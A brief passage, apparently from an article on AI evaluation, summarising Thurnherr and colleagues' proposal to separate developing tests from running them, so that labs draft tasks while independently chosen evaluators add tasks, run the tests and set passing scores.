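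Thurnherr and colleagues also note that the distinction between developing a test and running it is sometimes unclear. Separating the two jobs would let evaluators use the labs' knowledge more safely. A lab could describe the failures it worries about most and draft some of the tasks, and an evaluator the lab didn't choose could add other tasks, run the test and set the passing score.
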